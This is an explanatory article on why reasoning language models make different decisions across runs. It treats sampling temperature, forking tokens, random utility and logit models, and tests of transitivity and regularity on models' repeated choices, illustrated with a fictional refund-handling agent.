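# Stochastic choice in language models that reason by sampling, and majority voting over their answers

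## Why can a reasoning model decide differently each time?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time, selecting each piece partly by chance. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Companies use such models as agents that read requests and act on them, for instance by granting or refusing a refund. Because chance affects the working, two runs on the same request can reason differently and reach different decisions. Economists and psychologists have long studied people who choose differently on different occasions, which they call stochastic choice. Their models and tests can be tried on language models too.

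### From tokens to a decision

The small pieces of text are tokens. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe them as words, parts of words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary. At every step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. A formula with the name softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

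P(token i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Here u_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a sampling setting. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new logits for the next position.

If a model can choose only between two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Buchanan and Foster also note that all the probability moves to the top token as the temperature falls towards zero, and that every token in the vocabulary becomes equally likely as the temperature grows without limit, which makes the text incoherent. A temperature of zero therefore reduces the variability of a model's choices, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) notes, though some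 randomness can remain.

There would be little more to explain if the decision were a single token, as it is in Buchanan and Foster's study. Each model is given a menu of investment portfolios and must reply with one letter, so the researchers can calculate the probability of each choice directly from the logits if they have access to the model's internals. They liken the result to fast, associative judgement in people.

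A reasoning model generates a reasoning trace, the text leading up to a decision, before it generates the decision itself. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a format in which a pair of markers encloses the trace and the final answer follows the closing marker. The model samples a new trace in every run, and the probabilities it computes for its answer depend on that trace.

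### One refund request, three kinds of trace

In a fictional example, a customer-service agent must approve a customer's refund request (A), refer it to a human colleague (R) or decline it (D). The agent's reasoning traces fall into three kinds, depending on which consideration takes priority, and each kind implies a ranking of the options.

| Kind of trace | Probability | Ranking it implies | Decision |
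|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-first | 0.40 | A, then R, then D | Approve |
| Policy-first | 0.35 | D, then R, then A | Decline |
| Caution-first | 0.25 | R, then D, then A | Refer |

One run therefore approves with probability 0.40, declines with probability 0.35 and refers with probability 0.25. Two runs on identical requests end in the same decision only about 35% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345).

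A single sampled word can send a trace in a different direction. Suppose every trace opens with "The main thing here is the", and the next token is "customer", "policy" or "risk", with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The sampled token stays in the text, and every later logit depends on it. The trace goes on to discuss years of loyal orders if the token was "customer", or the terms of sale if it was "policy". By the time the model gives its verdict, the text so far nearly determines what it will be.

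In this toy version, we can calculate how temperature affects the decisions. If the probabilities above hold at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the chance of approval rises to 0.46 and the chance of referral falls to 0.18. At temperature 2 they are 0.37 and 0.29. A real trace can run to thousands of tokens, and temperature affects the sampling of every one, so the distribution of final decisions may not sharpen or flatten this neatly.

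### Where real traces fork

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such turning points, which they call forking tokens. They took one response as a base path and went through it token by token. Wherever another token had been reasonably likely, they substituted it, let the model finish the text many times, and recorded the final answers. This gave them the odds of each answer at every point along the path. Their opening example is a question about who the British head of state is. A response containing "The current year is 2021" leads toward Queen Elizabeth, while one with "2024" in the same place leads toward King Charles.

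That fork is easy to understand, since the year bears on the answer. Other forks were stranger, and some fell at punctuation marks or at the choice between "that" and "who". On one trivia question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely until token 34, when the odds shifted sharply to a wrong name, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues ran these experiments on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, so their results are better evidence that forks exist than of how often they occur today.

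Later papers also find forks. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which a model judges whether two financial values mean the same thing. The answer depends mainly on three token choices: "transferred" or "financial", "2024" or "2023", and finally "different" or "consistent". The model is close to certain at the other positions, and those tokens barely affect the outcome. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) tests a method that picks places to branch within a trace. In competition mathematics, it most often picks variables, digits and operators such as the equals sign.

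Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, look to training data to explain why a model would be undecided at such a point. They define a fork in the road as a point with several workable continuations where the text so far does not contain enough information to single one out. Worked solutions in training data usually show the path that succeeded but not the reason for taking it, so a model that imitates them learns to commit to a path without learning how to choose one.

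Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small models with a puzzle in which two branches lead away from the start and only one reaches the target. The models grew more confident at the fork during training, and by the end they were highly confident whether they chose the right branch or the wrong one. In a second experiment, the models were trained to solve school mathematics problems using equal numbers of solutions written in prose and in code. When each training problem came with only one style of solution, the trained model leaned heavily toward one style on any given problem. When each problem came with both, the model was more evenly balanced between them. How much a model varies from run to run therefore depends partly on the makeup of its training data, and a model that varies little is not necessarily more reliable.

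### The decision distribution

A model's decision distribution is the probability that it reaches each possible decision in a fixed situation. The situation includes the model's entire input and the sampling settings, such as temperature. For the refund request, the distribution is 0.40 for A, 0.25 for R and 0.35 for D.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the same idea as a sum. With x for the question, z for a trace and y for an answer,

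P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z).

The probability of answer y is the chance of drawing each possible trace times the chance that the trace ends in y, added up over all traces. In the refund case the sum has three terms, one for each kind of trace, and two of them are zero for any given decision. Nobody can compute the sum for a real model, because there are far too many possible traces, but one can estimate it by running the model many times on the same input and counting how often it answers y.

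The model's probabilities at the moment it writes the decision don't show how often it would reach that decision across runs. Bigelow and colleagues explain that the text before the last few tokens largely determines those tokens, so they are nearly certain whatever happened earlier. After a customer-first trace, the token "approve" might have a probability of 0.99, although 60% of runs on that request end in something else. Asking the model to answer without a trace doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting probability can differ from the sum over traces, and Zhou and colleagues keep the two separate.

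### How large the effect is in products

In the recorded talk *Office Hours* (2026), Rand Fishkin, a co-founder of the market-research company SparkToro, describes an attempt to measure how much answers vary in AI tools that the public uses. About 600 volunteers gave identical requests for recommendations to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search and sent in the answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, they ran 12 prompts, on subjects from chef's knives to cancer hospitals, 60 to 100 times each per platform, for a total of 2,961 runs. ChatGPT and Google's AI search returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order less than 0.1% of the time.

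The answers are less chaotic than these figures suggest, because a list offers many chances to differ. If each of ten brands appears in 75% of answers, independently of the others, two answers agree on whether to include any one brand 62.5% of the time, but agree on all ten only 0.9% of the time. The real data look similar. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands came up in 60% to 90% of responses. These frequencies held fairly steady even though the same list almost never appeared twice.

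Some of the variation may also come from the users rather than from sampling, because the volunteers used their own accounts with their usual settings. The work has not been peer reviewed. Fishkin disclosed that SparkToro's partner in it, Gumshoe.ai, sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

A test with only two possible answers comes closer to a decision. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from published business research was true or false, repeating an identical prompt ten times for each. They did this in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini. In the 2025 round, the model was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. Its answer changed at least once on the remaining 13% or so, down from about 20% the year before. "There were several cases where there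 were five true, five false," Cicek said, as quoted in HealthDay's *AI gets a D when judging scientific medical claims*.

Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, puts consistency at 73%, which leaves out the hypotheses that the model got wrong every time. That is the right figure for accuracy, but it understates stability, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten is perfectly stable.

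Yet 86.8% is probably off in the other direction. If a model has a 5% chance of departing from its usual answer on some hypothesis, ten runs will still all agree about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Ten runs are therefore enough to identify the hypotheses on which the model is badly split, but they miss many on which its answer changes only occasionally.

### What "the model's decision" can mean

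The model's "decision" on a refund request can mean the result of a single run, such as a refusal, which is what the customer experiences and what the company logs. It can also mean the whole decision distribution, as in "the agent approves such requests more often than it declines them". An agent can decline a request in one run and still be more likely to approve that same request than to decline it.

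It can also mean the outcome of a vote. A self-consistency vote samples several reasoning traces for one question and returns the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning that led to it. On the refund request, a vote over enough traces will almost always result in approval because approval is the most probable answer, even though most traces end in other answers.

So far, the list of options has been fixed. To study what happens when it changes, decision theorists use a stochastic choice function, a rule that gives the probability of choosing each option from every possible list, or menu. An ordinary theory of choice would instead predict a single option for each menu, a contrast that *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015) draws for the best-known family of stochastic choice models. For three options, *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) counts four menus that offer a choice: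 the full set and the three pairs.

If the refund agent works a night shift when no human colleague is available, it can only approve or decline. Customer-first traces still approve and policy-first traces still decline. The option that caution-first traces rank first is unavailable, so they end in their second choice, which is to decline. The agent now declines with probability 0.60 and approves with probability 0.40, so approval, the most likely decision on the full menu, is now the less likely one. This calculation treats the agent as a fixed distribution over rankings, which is how *Sparse Choice Models* (2010) defines a choice model. It assumes that the three kinds of trace stay in the same proportions when an option is removed. A real model reads the menu before reasoning, so a different menu may well change which traces it samples.

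## What kind of random-choice model is a sampled reasoner?

The night-shift calculation treats the refund agent as a fixed distribution over rankings, which decision theorists call a random utility model. Whether a real agent fits that description depends on how it decides. A language model that answers with a single token fits an even simpler description, at least while its logits stay the same. If it writes a reasoning trace first, the simpler description fails, and the random utility model may fail too.

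### One token as a noisy contest

Suppose the model has to answer at once, with one token. Softmax sampling then has an equivalent description. Give each token i its logit plus a random bonus,

U_i = u_i + T · ε_i,

and select the token with the highest total. The bonuses ε_i are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a draw below s is exp(−exp(−s)). The temperature T sets how large the bonuses are compared with the logits.

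To see why this gives the softmax formula, fix token i's own bonus at some value s. Token i wins if every other token j has a bonus below s + (u_i − u_j)/T. The bonuses are independent, so the probability that all the rivals fall short is a product of Gumbel probabilities, which simplifies to

exp(−exp(−s) · Σ_{j≠i} exp((u_j − u_i)/T)).

The next step is to average this over all values of s, weighting each by the Gumbel density, exp(−s) · exp(−exp(−s)). The density's second factor supplies the j = i term missing from the sum. If K is the completed sum, Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/T), the integrand is exp(−s) · exp(−K · exp(−s)). Substituting t = exp(−s) gives the integral of exp(−K·t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u_i/T) gives the softmax formula.

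In the earlier example of two tokens with logits 2 and 1, the lower-scoring token is chosen at temperature 1 only if its bonus exceeds the other's by more than 1, which happens 27% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the bonuses count for half as much, and the lower-scoring token is chosen 12% of the time.

Economists call this model the conditional logit, and Daniel McFadden developed it in the early 1970s to analyse people's choices. It is an independent-noise model, meaning that each option has a fixed score and the noise on one option is unrelated to the noise on any other. Buchanan and Foster state the equivalence as a proposition about language models. They point out that an economist has to infer a person's scores from that person's choices, while anyone with access to a model's internals can read its logits directly.

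Any set of nonzero probabilities over one fixed menu fits the formula exactly if each u_i is set to T times the logarithm of the probability of token i. An exact fit on one menu is therefore no evidence that the model has preferences. Buchanan and Foster accept this and treat stable preferences as a set of restrictions to test across menus, since the architecture does not guarantee them. A logit can also be high for reasons unrelated to the option, for instance because the model favours whatever is labelled "A". To remove that effect, Buchanan and Foster present each pair of portfolios twice with the labels swapped and take half the difference between the two logit gaps.

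Their result also covers only single-token choices. They describe what they measure as a model's default preference before it reasons, and they leave open whether that preference persists through a long chain of reasoning.

### Luce's axiom, and when it applies

Dividing one softmax probability by another gives the odds between two tokens:

P(i) / P(j) = exp((u_i − u_j)/T).

No other token's logit appears in this expression, so the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this property as an axiom about choice in 1959, and it is now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

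At temperature 1, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If software blocks the third token and rescales the other two probabilities, they become 0.73 and 0.27. The odds of choosing the first token over the second are about 2.7 to 1 in both cases.

The axiom holds here because blocking a token doesn't change the other logits. It need not hold when the prompt is rewritten, because a prompt that lists two options and one that lists three are different inputs, and the model computes new logits for each. Buchanan and Foster also note that the odds are invariant by construction within one prompt, but that invariance across prompts has to be tested. In their portfolio tests, invariance across prompts was the property that models satisfied least well.

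Some sampling settings break the axiom even when the logits stay fixed. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a threshold, and discards the rest. Buchanan and Foster switch it off because it would invalidate their representation. With the three tokens above and a threshold of 0.9, the first two together reach 0.91, so the third is never chosen. If software blocks the second token, the first has a probability of 0.88, which is below the threshold, so the third is kept and chosen 12% of the time. Whether the third token can be chosen over the first therefore depends on whether the second is available.

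### Adding the trace

For a reasoning model, the probability of a decision y is the sum over traces z introduced earlier. Written with M for the menu in the prompt, it is

P(y | M) = Σ_z P(z | M) · P(y | M, z).

If the decision is a single token, each P(y | M, z) is a softmax over the logits that the model computes after trace z. The decision distribution is therefore a weighted average of logit models, one for each trace.

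Econometricians use a similar formula, the mixed logit, to describe groups of people with different tastes, or one person whose tastes vary from day to day. Each set of tastes gives a logit model, and the overall choice probabilities are averages of these models' probabilities. For a sampled reasoner, the trace takes the place of the tastes.

An average of logit models is generally not a logit model, because a single trace can move the scores of several options at once. A paragraph in the trace about a customer's years of loyal orders makes approval more likely and the other two decisions less likely. Across runs, the options' scores then move together or in opposite directions, so the noise is no longer independent across options.

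### Why temperature does not simply rescale the decisions

Although changing the temperature never changes which next token is most probable, it can change which decision is most probable after a trace, because it acts separately at each point where the trace can branch.

Suppose a simpler refund agent can only approve or decline. At temperature 1, 40% of its traces open by citing policy, and all of these decline. The other 60% open with the customer's history and later reach a second fork, where 60% of these approve and 40% decline. The chance of approval is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the agent usually declines.

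| Temperature | Chance of approval when temperature acts at each fork | Chance of approval if temperature rescaled the final distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

At temperature 1, this agent refuses more often than it approves. Lowering the temperature makes it approve more often, until it always approves. This happens because the likelier branch at each fork leads toward approval, and every route to refusal includes the less likely branch at one of the forks. At a very low temperature, the agent follows only the path made up of the likeliest branch at every step.

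A small version of this problem arises even without reasoning. Some models have several tokens for what a reader would consider the same answer, such as "A" with and without a leading space. Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of these variants. The combined answer has a score of T · log Σ_r exp(u_r/T), where r runs over the variants, so its score depends on the temperature T. A decision to approve has a vast number of variants, since every trace that ends in approval is one.

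This matters when applying a measurement made at one temperature to another. For single-token choices, Buchanan and Foster suggest repeating their estimates at several temperatures and checking that a model's estimated attitude to risk stays the same while the sharpness of its choices changes in proportion. That pattern isn't guaranteed for decisions that follow a reasoning trace, so an estimate made at temperature 1 may not apply at other temperatures.

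### What happens when an option disappears

The original refund agent's traces are customer-first (0.40), policy-first (0.35) or caution-first (0.25). If these proportions are the same on every menu, the rankings determine its choices on all four menus.

| Menu | Approve (A) | Refer (R) | Decline (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, R, D | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| A, D | 0.40 | not available | 0.60 |
| A, R | 0.40 | 0.60 | not available |
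| R, D | not available | 0.65 | 0.35 |

When the menu contains only A and D, the odds of approval to refusal are 0.40 to 0.60. Adding referral changes them to 0.40 to 0.35, so independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, although the agent hasn't changed. If the agent satisfied Luce's axiom and still referred 25% of requests, the remaining 75% would keep the old odds, giving 0.30 for approval and 0.45 for refusal. Instead, the whole 25% comes from refusal, because only caution-first traces end in referral, and those traces end in refusal when referral isn't available.

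The independent-noise model cannot fit the agent's choices with any fixed set of scores, whatever the shape of the noise. In such a model, the chance that one option beats another grows with the gap between their scores. The agent prefers R to D 65% of the time and R to A only 60% of the time, so D must have a lower score than A. But it also prefers D to A 60% of the time, which would require D to have the higher score.

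A weaker property, regularity, does hold, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of an option already there. Adding R leaves approval at 0.40 and lowers refusal from 0.60 to 0.35. Every fixed distribution over rankings has this property, because any ranking that puts A above everything on the larger menu also puts A above everything on the smaller one. A is therefore at least as likely to be chosen from the smaller menu.

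### When the menu changes the reasoning

All of this assumes that the proportions of the three kinds of trace stay fixed. Suppose instead that they depend on the menu. When the menu is just A and D, 40% of traces are customer-first, as before. When the prompt also offers referral to a human colleague, mentioning a colleague makes customer-service language more likely at the first fork, and the customer-first share rises to 50%. Adding the third option therefore raises the probability of approval from 0.40 to 0.50, even though none of the extra approvals involves a referral.

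This breaks regularity, so no random utility model can describe the agent. Its choices on either menu alone can still be described as each trace choosing the top option in some ranking, but no single distribution over rankings fits both menus.

Real models allow this because the menu is part of the prompt. In the formula above, P(z | M) and P(y | M, z) are therefore both conditioned on M, whereas a random utility model requires the weights on the rankings to be the same for every menu. An agent may happen to meet this requirement on some set of menus, but its architecture gives no reason to assume that it does.

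An engineer could make the trace independent of which options are available by always listing all three decisions in the prompt and blocking unavailable ones only at the model's final token. If top-p sampling is off for that token, the final choice after each trace follows Luce's rule over fixed logits, which is a random utility model by the Gumbel argument. An average of random utility models with fixed weights is another random utility model, so regularity must hold, although independence of irrelevant alternatives can still fail. The drawback is that in some traces the model will argue carefully for a referral that nobody can carry out, and it must then choose between approving and declining based on reasoning that supports neither.

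Detecting a regularity failure takes many runs. With 100 runs on each menu, the difference between two approval rates near 0.40 and 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.07, so a measured rise of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. With 500 runs on each menu, the standard error falls to about 0.03.

### The complete test for a random utility model

Regularity is necessary for a random utility model. It is also sufficient with three options, but not with four or more. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak worked out a fuller set of conditions in 1960, and in 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved them sufficient for any finite set of options. Some distribution over rankings produces the choice probabilities on every menu if and only if those probabilities satisfy all of the conditions.

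Each condition concerns one option and one menu containing it. We can calculate from the choice probabilities how often the option must rank above everything else on the menu and below everything off it. This is a probability, so the condition requires only that the calculated number be zero or more.

The probability of approving on the menu of A and D, minus the probability of approving when R is added, gives the probability of the ranking R, then A, then D. For the original refund agent this is 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and none of its traces implies that ranking. The same calculation for refusal gives 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, which is the share of caution-first traces. For the agent whose reasoning changes with the menu, the calculation for approval gives 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, so the ranking R, then A, then D would need a negative probability.

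When two options are missing from the menu, the calculation subtracts the probability on each menu that adds one of them, then adds back the probability on the menu that adds both. With more missing options, it keeps alternating between subtracting and adding.

Another agent can also offer store credit (C). It approves 40% of requests when it can only approve or decline, 30% when referral is added, and 30% when store credit is added instead. Referral and store credit each take 10% of all requests away from approval when added alone. If a distribution over rankings produces the agent's choices, the two together can take away at most 20%, so the agent must approve at least 20% of requests when all four options are available. An approval rate of 10% would satisfy regularity, because every added option would still lower the rate, but no distribution over rankings could produce it. The condition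 fails because 0.40 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.10 = −0.10, which is negative.

The number of conditions grows quickly, from 12 with three options to 5,120 with ten, and checking them all requires choice probabilities for every possible menu. Block and Marschak's work also shows that these probabilities always determine the distribution over rankings uniquely only when there are three options or fewer. With four or more, quite different distributions can produce the same choice probabilities on every menu, so an agent's choices could fit a random utility model perfectly without revealing which rankings its traces follow.

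### What the randomness might mean

A distribution over rankings describes behaviour but does not explain it. Economists disagree about why a person chooses differently on different occasions. They have proposed several explanations, each with a counterpart in a reasoning trace.

| Reading of the randomness | What would vary between runs | What should reduce the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating taste | Which consideration takes priority | Instructions that fix the priorities |
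| Noisy learning | What the trace concludes about the facts | Clearer evidence or more checking |
| Random consideration | Which options come up in the trace at all | Requiring an assessment of every option |
| Trembling hand | Whether the final decision matches the trace's conclusion | Always taking the likeliest token at the last step |
| Deliberate randomisation | Which option a policy of mixing the decisions happens to select | Instructions to treat identical requests alike |

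The refund agent as described has fluctuating tastes, because its traces agree on the facts and differ on what matters most. Its choices on the full menu don't establish this, because an agent with one fixed ranking could make the same choices if options were often missing from its traces. Suppose this second agent prefers approving to referring and referring to declining. Declining comes up in every trace, approval in 40% of them and referral, independently, in about 42%. If the agent picks the highest-ranked option that comes up, it approves 40% of requests, refers 25% and declines 35%, exactly like the original. The two agents also behave identically when they can only approve or decline.

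The two agents choose differently when the menu is R and D. The agent with fluctuating tastes refers 65% of those requests, because both customer-first and caution-first traces prefer referral to refusal. The agent that overlooks options refers only the 42% in which referral comes up. An instruction to discuss every option before deciding would also distinguish them. The agent that overlooks options would then approve every time, while the agent with fluctuating tastes would remain about as variable as before, if the instruction did not shift its priorities.

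Trembling is easier to isolate in a language model than in a person. A researcher can save a trace, feed it back to the model and repeatedly sample only the decision. If the same trace sometimes ends in approval and sometimes in refusal, part of the randomness comes from the last step. Bigelow and colleagues' explanation of why final tokens are usually close to certain suggests that this part will often be small. If the model instead samples the wrong purchase date in the middle of a trace and then correctly applies the returns policy to it, the decision follows from the trace, and the error is in the information acquired during reasoning rather than a tremble in the final choice.

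Noisy learning fits best when the choice depends on an uncertain fact. If the agents disagree about whether a purchase falls within the 30-day returns period, a clear copy of the receipt should bring their decisions together. The receipt would do little to settle the choice of an agent that knows the date but wavers between loyalty and policy. Noisy learning doesn't guarantee regularity either, because the menu can itself be evidence (a fraud-referral option may suggest that fraud is common) and an agent may examine different facts depending on which options it is comparing.

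Reading the traces may not reveal which explanation applies, because a trace may justify a decision that something else caused. When Buchanan and Foster had four models reason before choosing a portfolio, reasoning did not reliably reduce the models' bias toward a particular position on the list, and they suggest that the traces may have rationalised the bias. Interventions are therefore better evidence than the stated reasons. A researcher can fix the priorities, supply the missing fact or require a discussion of every option, and see whether the decision distribution narrows.

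Deliberate randomisation is the hardest interpretation to apply to a language model. In *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018), an agent has preferences over lotteries and randomises because it prefers a particular mixture of the available options to any single one. The options can complement each other, so a new option may make an old one more attractive as part of a mixture. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that their model must therefore violate regularity, unlike random utility models.

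An agent can violate regularity without randomising on purpose. The refund agent whose approvals rose from 40% to 50% violated it because the wording of its prompt changed. The random draw also takes place in the sampling software, outside the network that computes the logits, so variation between runs isn't evidence that the model randomised on purpose. A developer could instead have intended the randomness, as when Buchanan and Foster trained a small model to choose between portfolios with odds they had specified in advance.

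Adding "decide by a coin flip" to the menu would give better evidence, because the agent could then randomise openly. An agent that regularly chooses the coin flip over approving or declining outright is at least behaving as though it prefers a mixture. Another test is to put ten identical requests into one conversation and ask for a decision on each. If an agent approves half of all requests and decides each one independently, it will approve exactly five out of ten about 25% of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that it is balancing its decisions. Separate runs can't show this, because the model has no record in one run of what it decided in another.

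## Do a model's repeated choices fit a single preference ordering?

In the tests so far, a model's majority choices fit a single ranking, with occasional exceptions. But the exact frequencies of its choices are usually inconsistent with one fixed set of scores plus noise, and in the one large test with menus of many sizes, no fixed distribution over rankings could produce them either. Much of this evidence comes from models that had to answer immediately, so it applies only indirectly to models that reason first.

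### Why one reversed choice proves nothing

Suppose we offer the refund agent each pair of decisions once, and it picks referral over refusal, refusal over approval, and approval over referral. No ranking agrees with all three choices, even though each of the agent's traces follows a consistent ranking. The cycle appears because each run draws a new trace. The agent picks referral over refusal 65% of the time, refusal over approval 60% of the time, and referral over approval 60% of the time, so three separate runs, one for each pair, form a cycle in one direction or the other 24% of the time (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.40 × 0.60).

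A useful test therefore measures how often the model picks each option. Researchers repeat each comparison many times, or read the probabilities from the model if the answer is a single token. They then check whether a given kind of chooser could have produced those rates, allowing for sampling error.

Three conditions matter most for pairs. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at least half the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of the other two rates. The third condition applies to any mixture of consistent rankings. A ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z, so

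P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

| x over y | y over z | x over z | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | holds | holds | possible |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | holds | fails | possible |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | fails | fails | possible |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | holds | fails | impossible |

The second row is the refund agent, with referral as x, refusal as y and approval as z. The last two rows are examples that Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) give in *Do large language models rank moral values?* to show that a model can pass weak transitivity and fail the mixture condition, or the reverse.

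Researchers can also compare the two conditions by how well each predicts the observed choices. A February 2025 transitivity benchmark for language models did this with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the observed choices under one condition by their probability under the other.

### Models that had to answer at once

Buchanan and Foster ran six checks on twelve models, seven with open weights and five commercial ones, none of which reasoned before answering. The portfolios came from a grid of 170 combinations of expected return and risk. To test transitivity, they compared portfolios in pairs within groups of three and checked whether the third comparison agreed with the ranking the first two implied.

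Eleven of the twelve models were consistent on at least 95.7% of these triples, and four of those were consistent on all of them. The paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score, but its results table lists Claude 4.5 Haiku at 85.7%. All twelve models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, so they passed the monotonicity check. They also passed the continuity check. When the researchers gradually moved one portfolio from worse to better than a fixed alternative, each model's preference eventually switched to it.

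These checks are lenient because they record only which option is more likely. A model that picks x over y 51% of the time gets the same mark as one that picks x 99% of the time. Results were much worse on the two checks that use the size of the preference.

One of them offered the same portfolio under both labels and gave an even split a score of 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest at 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so they picked the same label almost every time. Favoring one label does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide the choice between two that are nearly equally good.

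The other added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals on return and on risk, and measured whether the odds between the originals changed. Scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the shift were the same on every menu, 0.122 would mean that the odds changed about 15-fold, and 0.920 that they changed by about 17%. A 15-fold change barely affects the model's choices if it raises the odds from 100 to 1 to 1,500 to 1, but if the odds start out even, it raises the probability of choosing one portfolio from 50% to 94%. Buchanan and Foster likewise conclude that the instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent.

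Changes like these can also violate regularity, which forbids an option from becoming more likely to be chosen when the menu grows. If a model never picks the inferior third portfolio, the original two still share all the probability, so any change in their odds means that one of them has become more likely. The index measures odds rather than probabilities, so it doesn't show how large these gains are.

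### Moral choices, and the trouble with averages

Wasson and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick pairs of short scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Unlike portfolios, the scenarios had no numbers to compare. Each violated one of seven principles. For example, a boy setting traps to kill stray cats represented physical harm, and an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans represented disloyalty.

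Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers tested every pair at six levels of severity and with the two scenarios in both orders, which gave 12 sets of comparisons per model and 60 across all models. They turned reasoning off and read each choice probability from the first token.

Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak transitivity. Only 8 followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of those. A mixture of rankings could explain 13 of the 60 sets.

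The models look far more erratic here than with portfolios partly because of the scoring, which fails a whole set if any one of its 35 triples is inconsistent. Of the 60 sets, 24 failed weak transitivity, 15 of them because of a single triple. The failed sets contain 39 inconsistent triples in total, so about 98% of the 2,100 triples across all 60 sets were consistent. A model that picked its favourite in each pair by coin flip would produce cycles in about 25% of triples.

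The low score for mixtures, 13 out of 60, is also weak evidence against them, because a model can fail the test while nearly always following one ranking. If a model picks x over y 99% of the time and y over z 99% of the time, a mixture of rankings must pick x over z at least 98% of the time. A model that does so 95% of the time fails, even though its choices agree with a single ranking at least 95% of the time on every pair. Some of the sets that passed the 90% test failed the mixture test. The researchers read the probabilities directly, so there is no sampling error, and the test allows for small misses only through a numerical tolerance. The manuscript has an empty placeholder where the value of that tolerance should be.

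Swapping the order of the two scenarios changed the ranking, or the triples that broke it, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and severity. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other, and most of the other principles also switched ends. A strong enough preference for one position can create a ranking by itself. If the scenarios within each pair follow the same overall sequence, a model that always picks the first one will look perfectly transitive, and its ranking will flip when researchers reverse the order.

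Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many evaluations do. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied both weak transitivity and the mixture condition. Their rankings were nearly the same, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages after failing it on all 12 individual sets. Averaging sets that fit a mixture always produces another that fits, but averaging sets that don't fit can also produce one that does, because deviations in opposite directions cancel.

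Averaging choice probabilities across contexts can also turn consistent rankings into a cycle, as combining votes can in an election. In an example from the same paper, a model picks x over y, y over z and x over z with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one context, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each context fits a single ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which favor x over y, y over z and z over x.

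### One scale with noise, or several orderings?

The contexts in that example could be hidden inside the model, with each run drawing one of them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that this is why models' choices look inconsistent. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks:

- which of two US cities has the larger population
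- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life
- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should hit, based on the Moral Machine experiment

Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Every model received every pair in both orders and under four prompt wordings, with random letters as labels. The models answered each version several times at their default temperature, though the paper does not state how many.

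The researchers first tested strong transitivity. For each triple of items x, y and z, they measured how far the rate of choosing x over z fell short of the larger of the rates for x over y and y over z, then averaged the shortfalls. Chance alone produces some shortfall, so for a baseline they ranked the items by average win rate, fitted a rising curve that predicts each pair's result from the gap between the two items' averages, and simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve. In nearly all cases, the observed shortfall was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

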